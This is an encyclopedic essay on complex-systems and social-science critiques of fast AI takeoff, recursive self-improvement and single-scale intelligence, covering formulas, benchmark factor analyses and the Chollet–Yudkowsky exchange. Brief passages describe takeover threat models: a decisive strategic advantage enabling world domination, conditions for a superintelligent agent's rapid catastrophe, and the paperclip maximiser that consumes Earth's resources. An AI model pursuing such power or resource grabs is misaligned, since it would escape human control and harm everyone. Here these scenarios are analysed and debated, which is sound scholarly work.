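# Complex-systems critiques of fast takeoff and superintelligence

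## The takeoff scenario and the researchers who dispute it

Fast takeoff is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days, months or about a year. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The starting point is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. Recursive self-improvement drives the transition, as AI helps to build better AI, which is in turn better at building AI. Researchers call this process an intelligence explosion when it speeds up and carries AI far beyond human ability.

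The speed of takeoff matters because it determines how much time governments, companies and everyone else would have to react. Many people who build AI take the scenario seriously. Those who doubt it include researchers who study complex systems, such as economies and ecosystems, and scholars in science and technology studies (STS), who study how society and technology shape each other. They dispute different parts of an argument that took shape between 1965 and 2014.

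### From Good to Bostrom

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, wrote the argument down in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

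The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left the repetition implicit, with the first AI creating a second, the second a third, and so on. Good's passage leaves open how much better each machine is than the last and how long each round takes, and much of the later dispute is about these two questions.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after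 2030. He expected rapid change by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would open a similar gap. Vinge also described how the Singularity might never happen, with hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complex design work behind it. Some complexity researchers make a similar argument today.

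Neither man explained why a self-improving machine should behave differently from science, which also builds on its own results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, offered an explanation in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Natural selection produced cats, but the genes of cats do not redesign natural selection (sex and DNA are rare examples of products that did change the process). Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but with the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases, whatever made the improvements stayed almost the same while its products accumulated. An AI that rewrote its own design would improve its ability to make further improvements, so Yudkowsky considers the past pace of progress a poor guide. In a 2008 post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he concluded that such a process should either flatline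 or "FOOM", with progress at a human pace extremely unlikely.

One objection is that each gain might require exponentially more effort than the one before. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on the human lineage and does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step. This is a single case, from a process very unlike software engineering, and he grants that such analogies support qualitative predictions at best.

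In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the matter as a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so when it is high, a lot of work produces little improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, summarises how Bostrom expected each to change. He expected optimisation power to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and people. Later the system would pass the point he called the crossover, after which its own work would drive most of its further improvement. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, since a project could buy more hardware, a machine could read the whole internet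 quickly, and a single missing insight might be all that held the software back. He concluded that a takeoff within minutes to days (his "fast") or months to years ("moderate") was likely, though he did not exclude one lasting decades or longer.

To reach the crossover and start an explosion, an improving product has to account for a large share of the work that goes into improving it. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. Suppose Google's engineers make web searches 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company then saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last. This feedback loop is too weak for anyone to notice.

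Sebastian Benthall, an information scientist, worked through the algebra. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote the formula as dI/dt = O/R, with I for intelligence, O for optimisation power and R for recalcitrance. Let O = aI + b, where aI is the system's own contribution and b that of outside researchers. If R is a constant, the rate of growth rises in step with intelligence, and intelligence grows exponentially. Now let recalcitrance rise with intelligence too, so that R = cI + d. As I becomes large, the rate of growth settles at a/c. With a = 2 and c = 1, the system gains about two units of intelligence per unit of time however clever it has become. That is growth in a straight line, and nothing explodes. (Later models gather both effects into one number, the returns exponent, which expresses how strongly present capability speeds further progress.)

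Benthall's complaint that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance is a little unfair. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, replied to a similar critic in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, where it quoted Bostrom's remark that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". Both sides therefore accept that recalcitrance eventually rises, but they disagree about whether it rises early enough to matter.

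### Five premises

Between them, these writers rely on five premises:

1. Intelligence is one quantity, so that it makes sense to speak of a machine having more and more of it.
2. The loop strengthens itself: each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker.
3. No slow step stops it. Experiments, chip factories and the collection of data either keep up or turn out not to matter.
4. The change is abrupt, well above the trend that came before.
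5. Capability brings power over the world, and does so quickly.

These premises are not equally important. Defenders of the scenario say they do not rely on the first. MIRI quotes Bostrom as calling his equations "intended for illustration only", and prefers a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that avoids the word intelligence. In that version, if systems with greater programming ability can create systems with still greater programming ability, and if other reasoning skills rise with it, then those skills should explode unless something prevents it. This still depends on the second premise and on the link between programming ability and other reasoning skills. The fifth premise is hardly present in Good. Bostrom made it explicit with his "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough for complete world domination.

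Hendrik Luuk, a scientist at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, divides the later part of the scenario into more steps. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, assumes that a superintelligent agent already exists and gives four further conditions for a catastrophe within a couple of weeks. The agent must have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly; it must turn that knowledge into control quickly; the knowledge and control together must be enough to do the damage; and the misuse must follow quickly. A critic who refutes one condition rules out any catastrophe that depends on it, but there may be other ways a catastrophe could happen. Luuk objects that physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter, but concedes that this objection is weaker in purely digital fields, where a test can take almost no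 time.

### Who the critics are

A complex system consists of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can predict by studying each part alone. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Such systems often contain feedback, where an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause, as when withdrawals from a bank frighten other customers into withdrawing. They also have thresholds. Fire in a sparse forest burns itself out, but above a certain density of trees it can cross the whole forest. An intelligence explosion would itself be a feedback loop that had crossed a threshold, and some complex-systems models predict one, so these properties do not in themselves favour slow change.

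Several of the critics belong to the tradition of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico founded in 1984 to study complex systems across disciplines. Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist who has studied analogy and abstraction in machines. David Krakauer is an evolutionary theorist and a long-time head of the institute. James Evans is a sociologist who studies how scientific communities produce knowledge. Stuart Kauffman is a theoretical biologist, and researchers now also apply his models of evolution to technology.

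Evans has also argued, with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, that treating large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. They class the models as cultural and social technologies. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, organise relations and information among people. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi trace today's debate to Vinge and the science fiction of the 1990s, and hold that the real Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. They allow that AI may prove comparable in importance to markets, bureaucracies and democracy.

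Their essay draws on STS but doesn't quite belong to it. STS scholars ask who builds a technology, whose interests it serves, and what organisations have to change before it works. Farrell and Shalizi single out JoAnne Yates, whose work shows how innovations in bureaucracy made coordination possible on a massive scale. In their view, STS scholars often care more about how technologies reflect political power than about the detailed behaviour of individuals, while the "rationalist" circles that dominate debate in the AI world start from individual rational agents and have only recently turned to collective behaviour. This contrast may be too sharp, but it helps explain why the two camps so often talk past each other.

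Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who draw on research into diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology into use and the changes in habits, firms and rules that this requires. They mostly dispute the fifth premise. Other critics reach some of the same conclusions without starting from complexity science or STS. François Chollet is an AI engineer who designs tests of abstract reasoning, Ramez Naam is a technologist and novelist, and Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher who trains open language models.

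### Impossible, ill-defined, or wrong about speed

The boldest critics hold that an intelligence explosion cannot happen. Benthall comes close to this view with an argument about prediction, which he considers part of any real intelligence. An ideal predictor starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data, so it could improve in only four ways. It can calculate the update more accurately until the calculation is perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose better prior beliefs, because anything that would justify the choice is itself data. The fourth way is to get more and better data, which requires interacting with the outside world. Rewriting its own software can therefore improve the predictor only up to a limit.

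Benthall's reasoning is sound, but it shows only that limits exist, not that present systems are near them. AI companies also buy hardware and data all the time. Benthall grants that his argument is not decisive.

A different complaint is that the scenario is too ill-defined to be true or false. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports a version from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who argues that growth that looks exponential on one measure of intelligence looks linear on another, and that nobody has settled which measure is right. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every automated loop needs a signal that stands in for human judgement, such as a test that marks computer code right or wrong, and success on tasks with such a signal need not carry over to tasks without one.

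MIRI answers the complaint about vagueness with a story. A Sumerian merchant, soon after the invention of writing, predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. Although that quantity is hopelessly vague, the prediction would have told him something true. The story supports vague forecasts of direction, but it gives much less support to a forecast of superintelligence within months, since a claim about rates needs something to measure. Modellers have noticed this problem, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes recent work that measures an AI's computational efficiency instead. Ord adds that such work models an efficiency explosion, which is not the same as an intelligence explosion.

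The most modest criticism is that the scenario is wrong about speed and scale. The philosopher Dan Williams states it most clearly in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim includes both a direction and a speed. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, among whom he counts Narayanan, but thinks their best arguments challenge only the speed and the scale. Self-improvement may be slower than the enthusiasts expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. He finds none of these arguments conclusive, so he thinks a responsible sceptic must allow that the enthusiasts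 might be right.

The forecasting record also supports him. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. One such result does not establish a takeoff, but it is a reason to be wary of declaring a capability out of reach. Williams's scheme fits Narayanan and Kapoor well. It fits Farrell and Shalizi less well, because they reject the picture of AI as an agent climbing a scale and so have no particular view on how fast it climbs.

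By December 2026 the leading laboratories speak openly of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has gone further and declared that the singularity has already begun, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Some companies count any contribution from AI to the next model, which has been routine for years, while others count only a loop without human help, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In September Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. AI also accounts for part of Anthropic's recent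 acceleration, according to an outside assessment. AI has solved famous open problems too. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open question in mathematics. Axios reported, though, that as of August people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

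## Whether intelligence is a single quantity that can be raised

Claiming that one machine is more intelligent than another requires only a way to rank them. The fast-takeoff scenario holds that intelligence grows at an accelerating rate, so it also requires a scale that measures how much more intelligent each system is than the last. For self-improvement to continue, the ability that increases in each new system must also be the one that builds the next. A common objection is that no such quantity exists.

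The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity is a weaker argument against superintelligence than it appears. A system that far exceeded the best humans at virtually every cognitive task would be ahead on every dimension, and no one would need to combine the dimensions into one score to see that. The number of dimensions therefore matters less than how they affect one another. No system could lead on all of them if improving one ability always weakened another, but one might if gains spread across abilities or if developers could improve each ability separately.

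### Many kinds of thinking

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made the best-known case against a single scale in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium. He objects that Bostrom depicts intelligence like loudness, on a single scale that rises from a small animal to a genius and well beyond. Kelly asks readers to rank animals including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence, but no measurement exists that could rank them. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can, and a calculator does arithmetic better than anyone. He concludes that "smarter than humans" means nothing, and that an intelligence explosion would look less like a bomb than like the Cambrian explosion, when many new forms of animal appeared.

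Even if all of this is true, a machine could still outdo people at everything. Kelly therefore also relies on the engineer's maxim that nothing can be best on every dimension at once, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialists. He gives no evidence that this limit lies anywhere near human ability. An essay written in reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, points out that brains have to run on little energy, fit through a birth canal and manage a social life. A machine without those constraints could devote more of its resources to problem-solving. Different mental abilities also tend to go together in humans, which is hard to reconcile with a tight trade-off between them.

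Alison Gopnik describes a more specific trade-off. She holds that general intelligence does not exist, in people or machines, according to *Transmission Versus Truth* (2025), the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of one of her lectures. Children explore, adults exploit what they know, and elders care for others and pass on culture, and each role needs capacities that interfere with the other two. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) illustrates the conflict between exploring and exploiting with the choice between a favourite restaurant, which guarantees a good meal but no new information, and a new one, which guarantees new information but not a good meal. Searching for ideas involves the same conflict. A learner who makes only small changes to a current theory soon has something usable, but can get stuck there and miss a much better theory that is very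 different. Trying very different theories may lead the learner to the better one, but wastes a lot of time on the way.

The trade-off between exploring and exploiting is real, but it limits only one mind at one moment. Gopnik herself describes how organisms avoid it. Honeybees divide the work between scouts and workers, and humans divide it between childhood and adulthood. Software could do the same more easily, by running some copies that explore and others that exploit.

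Melanie Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be separated into parts, as Kelly proposes. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. One is the belief that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Another is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. In her view, human reasoning is bound up with the body, the emotions, culture and common sense, and nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality could exist without them. She therefore has doubts about Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine ingenious enough to conquer the world lacks basic common sense and uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips.

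In an essay for *Science*, Mitchell (2024) applied this view to self-improvement. She writes that most cognitive scientists would agree that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale and dial it up or down. If human-level intelligence is a complex combination of abilities and also depends on society and culture, a system's intelligence probably won't have easy access to its own software, much as people can't re-engineer their brains to become smarter.

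The comparison with brains is the weakest part of Mitchell's argument. An AI's code and training procedure are files, and AI systems already help to write such files. The comparison holds better for the trained network, since nobody fully understands the billions of numbers inside it. But engineers have built better models for years without understanding the old ones, and an AI could do the same. Her evidence about the body and the emotions concerns only the route to intelligence that evolution took. Kelly, though also a critic, points out that engineers took a different route from evolution when they built aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

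### No free lunch

Some critics go further and look for a mathematical reason why no mind can be good at everything. They usually cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert, now at the Santa Fe Institute, and William Macready published for search problems in 1997.

Wolpert and Macready proved that every search method performs the same when averaged equally over all possible problems. In a simple case, three boxes in a row each either hold a coin or are empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. A player may open two boxes and keep what is inside. Anna and Ben both open the left box first. If it holds a coin, Anna opens the middle box next, and if it is empty, she opens the right one. Ben does the opposite. Over all eight arrangements, each of them finds eight coins. No other rule does better, because when every arrangement is equally likely, an open box gives no information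 about a closed one.

If coins come in clumps, so that the middle box never differs from both of its neighbours, then coin–empty–coin and empty–coin–empty cannot occur. In the six remaining arrangements, Anna finds seven coins and Ben finds five, so a little structure in the world is enough to make one method better than another.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) warns against reading the theorems as a claim that all problems are equally likely. He uses that assumption as a tool for proving other things. He also warns against dismissing the theorems because real-world problems are not equally likely. Knowing that some problems are likelier than others is not enough to choose a method, since a method succeeds only if it matches the problems it meets. For example, if the two missing arrangements had been coin–coin–empty and empty–empty–coin, Ben would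 have won, seven coins to five.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes a sharper version of the theorem. All methods tie on a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the boxes in any of those problems always produces another problem in the set. The clumped coins fail this test because shuffling coin–empty–empty can produce empty–coin–empty, which is not in the set. Problems of practical interest are unlikely to pass it either.

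There is also evidence that real-world data has the kind of structure that one learner can exploit in many fields. Almost all random data is incompressible, meaning that no short program can reproduce it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets well below the length that random labels would need. They also took tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks, reshaped them into images, and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The images looked like nothing in nature, but the networks still learned rules that held for new cases. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards simple patterns that real data and neural networks share.

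The neuroscientist Erik Hoel concedes that the theorem covers every conceivable problem, likely or not. In a 2017 essay, since updated, on The Intrinsic Perspective, he relies instead on a looser principle that adapting to one thing always handicaps a system at another. His example is an organism hardier than a tardigrade, quicker to multiply than bacteria and better at hunting than a pack of orcas. He argues that such an organism is conceivable but that evolution could never produce it, and he thinks the same of superintelligence. A reader replied under the essay that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and humans may be far from it. The reader's argument is stronger, because Hoel's organism must beat every specialist in its own niche, whereas a superintelligence only has to beat people. Hoel now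 expects human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### A formal definition

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later at Google DeepMind, tried to define the scale that Kelly says cannot exist. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that sends an agent observations and rewards and receives actions in return. A game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land would count. The formula is

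Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

If one environment needs 3 bits to describe and another needs 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.1, while a specialist that earns the full 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.03. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards. AIXI has the highest score. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every possible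 environment and always picks the action with the best expected outcome.

Because simple environments count for more, the no-free-lunch result does not apply. But nobody can calculate the score, since no program can compute K in general. The ranking of two agents can also change with the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, admit that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the weights. They rest on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score especially well, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

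A single scale of intelligence is possible, but this establishes little. A decathlon score also combines ten events into one number, even though running and throwing are different abilities. The takeoff scenario depends on the empirical claim that abilities tend to rise together.

### Why test scores rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Charles Spearman noticed it in 1904, and later researchers have found it across many cultures. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single factor, a weighted combination of all the scores, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores between people.

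Spearman attributed the correlations among test scores to a common cause, which he called *g*, for general intelligence, and thought of as a kind of mental energy. In his view, people have different amounts of it, and this raises or lowers their performance on every test. But the statistics do not show that such a cause exists. If twelve tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the main factor must account for 54% of the variation, whatever produced the correlations. One can therefore accept *g* as a summary of test scores and deny that it causes them. This distinction is central to David Krakauer's study of AI, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

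Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 how the pattern could arise without a common cause. They borrowed a model from ecology, where mutualism means that species help each other to grow, and applied it to mental abilities as a child develops:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Cᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Cᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ its growth rate and Cᵢ the ceiling it would reach alone. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability nears its ceiling. The second term adds the help it gets from every other ability xⱼ, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn history. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that help.

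In a model with only two abilities, each helping the other grow with strength m, growth stops when x₁ = C₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = C₂ + mx₁, where C₁ and C₂ are the ceilings the abilities would reach without that help. If the two ceilings vary equally from person to person and are unrelated, the finished abilities still correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.25 the correlation is 0.47, about the same as between human tests, although nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence.

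The two readings differ about what happens when somebody improves one ability directly. If the abilities have a common cause, improving that cause raises all of them. In the mutualism model with m = 0.25, raising the ceiling of the first ability by 1 raises that ability by 1.07 and the second by 0.27, so most of the gain is in the first ability. However, critics can't conclude from this that having many separate abilities rules out an explosion, because as m approaches 1 the two abilities raise each other without limit.

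### Whether AI benchmark scores follow one factor

Language models show the same pattern as people, and more strongly. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had also expected separate factors for four kinds of ability, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and a narrow set of tests makes a general factor look stronger. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

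Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looks at newer and harder tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Its Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that a model's expected score depends on how far its capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. It assumes a single dimension, but its predicted scores mostly match the real ones, which they wouldn't if that assumption were badly wrong. A separate analysis that derives the dimensions from the data finds a first component that accounts for about half of the variation in scores, with positive weights on every benchmark.

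That analysis also found a weak second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models at one end of it were good at acting as agents on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Nearly all of these models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is where the paper's title comes from.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation is 0.79 within a category such as coding or mathematics and 0.68 between categories, a surprisingly small difference. But a model released years after another will beat it on almost any test because it was developed with far more computing power, and this alone can produce high correlations.

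Krakauer tried to account for time by grouping the models by release date. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step arrived. He suggests that a second factor may then have appeared, separating depth of search from breadth of recall. The result is suggestive, but the last group contains only four models, and he says the split cannot be confirmed statistically. The strongest models were also close to full marks on some of the tests by then, which leaves little variation to analyse.

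The data therefore support a general factor among AI models but don't show what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The author takes the Claude component and companies' heavy spending on specialised training data as some evidence for the contingent world.

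None of this puts humans and machines on one scale. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to do so, but some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single level of difficulty is right for them. The index also doesn't settle how fast capability is growing. The distance between two values depends on the statistical model behind them, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. Walsh's complaint that the shape of the curve depends on the measure therefore applies to this index too.

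### Famous proofs and uneven skills

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best new evidence on generality. General-purpose models helped settle major open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. These models also write software and answer everyday questions, yet they got there before purpose-built mathematics programs. This counts against Kelly and Hoel's 2017 argument that specialists always beat generalists. Four researchers at the University of California San Diego argue in a *Nature* comment, reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that today's systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

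The same results are weaker evidence for a single underlying ability. Computers can often check mathematical answers, which makes mathematics unusually easy to train for, and companies have trained for it hard. In Epoch AI's analysis, earlier Claude models stood out for being weak at advanced mathematics compared with their other skills, but Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The weakness was therefore not a permanent trade-off, though nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it disappeared because general ability rose or because the company trained specifically to remove it.

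Meanwhile, performance elsewhere stayed uneven. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) links this "jagged" profile to particular missing abilities, above all metacognition, the habit of monitoring one's own work and correcting course. In its example, the coding agent Claude Code worked on a chess endgame with tools and feedback available but did not recover from its mistakes.

This matters for long tasks. A system that makes a fatal mistake on 2% of steps finishes a hundred-step task only 13% of the time. A person who errs on 5% of steps but catches nine out of ten mistakes finishes 61% of the time, despite making mistakes more often. The paper concedes that later models may fix this failure. But a system can evidently be superhuman at some things while lacking an ability that most adults have, as one would expect if Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions.

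### Whether ability at AI research is enough

Defenders of the scenario answer that an explosion needs AI that is good at AI research, not a universal scale of intelligence. In their view, it doesn't matter whether the same system can grease a car or tell a joke. The reply to Kelly and Hoel is similarly limited to the skills that matter for predicting and influencing the world. Chalmers's version of the argument is also compatible with this answer, since it is framed in terms of programming ability instead of intelligence.

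This answer works against Kelly's claim that the whole idea is meaningless. People can measure research output, at least roughly, and a loop that improves it is coherent. But AI research itself takes many skills, including writing code, choosing which experiments are worth running, noticing when a result is wrong and deciding what to try next. A system can be brilliant at writing code and mediocre at deciding what to try next. Long research projects demand the metacognition that *Cognitive Dark Matter* finds missing, so the dispute over whether ability has many dimensions recurs within AI research.

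Even if the loop did run away and produce a superhuman AI researcher, the reply also does not explain how that system would become a superintelligence, which by definition exceeds people at virtually everything. In Epoch AI's deep world, the other skills would follow with little extra work, because whatever made the system better at research would also make it better at law, medicine and persuasion. In the mutualism model, part of the gain would carry over to other skills. In the contingent world, none of it would, and the system would have to learn each other skill separately, with separate training data and tests.

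It might do that very quickly for skills it can practise inside a computer, such as programming or mathematics. Its speed at research would help much less where the data has to come from patients, laboratories or negotiations with real people.

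## Intelligence as a property of groups, tools and institutions

The first farmers had much the same brains as people today, yet their descendants have built computers and walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign of how slow progress is when the minds behind it don't improve. Many complexity researchers and social scientists argue instead that, since brains stayed the same, people's added power must have come from language, writing, tools, markets and laws, which let each person use what others know. On this view, a machine with a better mind than any human's would gain less than proponents of fast takeoff expect, because it would still depend on the same culture and organisations.

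### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet made this case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem and says that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. Yudkowsky replies that one mind can still be more general than another in a world that contains patterns, and illustrates this with coins. A rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73% is perfect for one bent coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails that gives 151/227, or about 67%, and with enough tosses the estimate approaches the bias of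 any coin. A person can also learn a coin's bias, and can notice that heads–tails–tails keeps repeating, a pattern that Laplace's rule cannot detect.

Chollet's second premise is that a mind needs a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild, for example, never fully acquire language. He concludes that tuning a brain cannot raise intelligence indefinitely, just as a faster conveyor belt cannot by itself raise a factory's output. Yudkowsky answers that human children have always had other people around them, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could develop alone, but an engineer might be able to build one. He adds that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. But it could generate as many games as it needed, and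 the rules determined who won each one, conditions that few questions in medicine or politics meet.

Chollet then argues that if intelligence brought power in proportion, the people with the highest IQs would be taking over the world, and they are not. Yudkowsky thinks this shows only that human brains are all very similar, since Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. He adds that nobody could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would build rockets.

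The reply is convincing about how little human brains vary. Yudkowsky's repeated comparison with chimpanzees proves less, because humans differ from chimpanzees in culture as well as in brains. The brain clearly matters, since a chimpanzee that grew up in a city would not become an engineer. But a human who grew up alone in a jungle would not build a rocket either, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap in ability is due to brains.

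Chollet's most important premise about takeoff is that brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. He argues that it takes a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and mathematics, to produce a superhuman AI, and that such an AI could no more produce a better one by itself than any person could. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, but even then a year of progress would take about a week. Chollet's premise requires a factor close to one, which is hard to believe.

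Finally, Chollet says that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time and that progress has been linear, because bottlenecks and the cost of coordination absorb the gains. He also claims that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially. Yudkowsky points to world GDP, which refutes the claim but is weak support for a fast takeoff, since an economy can grow exponentially at 3% a year and take 23 years to double. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies and would not expect the same of a single unified agent. He gives little evidence for that.

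### Models as summaries of human text

Chollet concluded that an intelligence explosion is impossible, which is very hard to establish. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues present a more modest version of the collective view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They group large models with print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

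Farrell and colleagues also argue that large models lack the abilities of intelligent agents, which act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do these things, but they consider large models a different kind of thing, which more data and computing power will not turn into agents.

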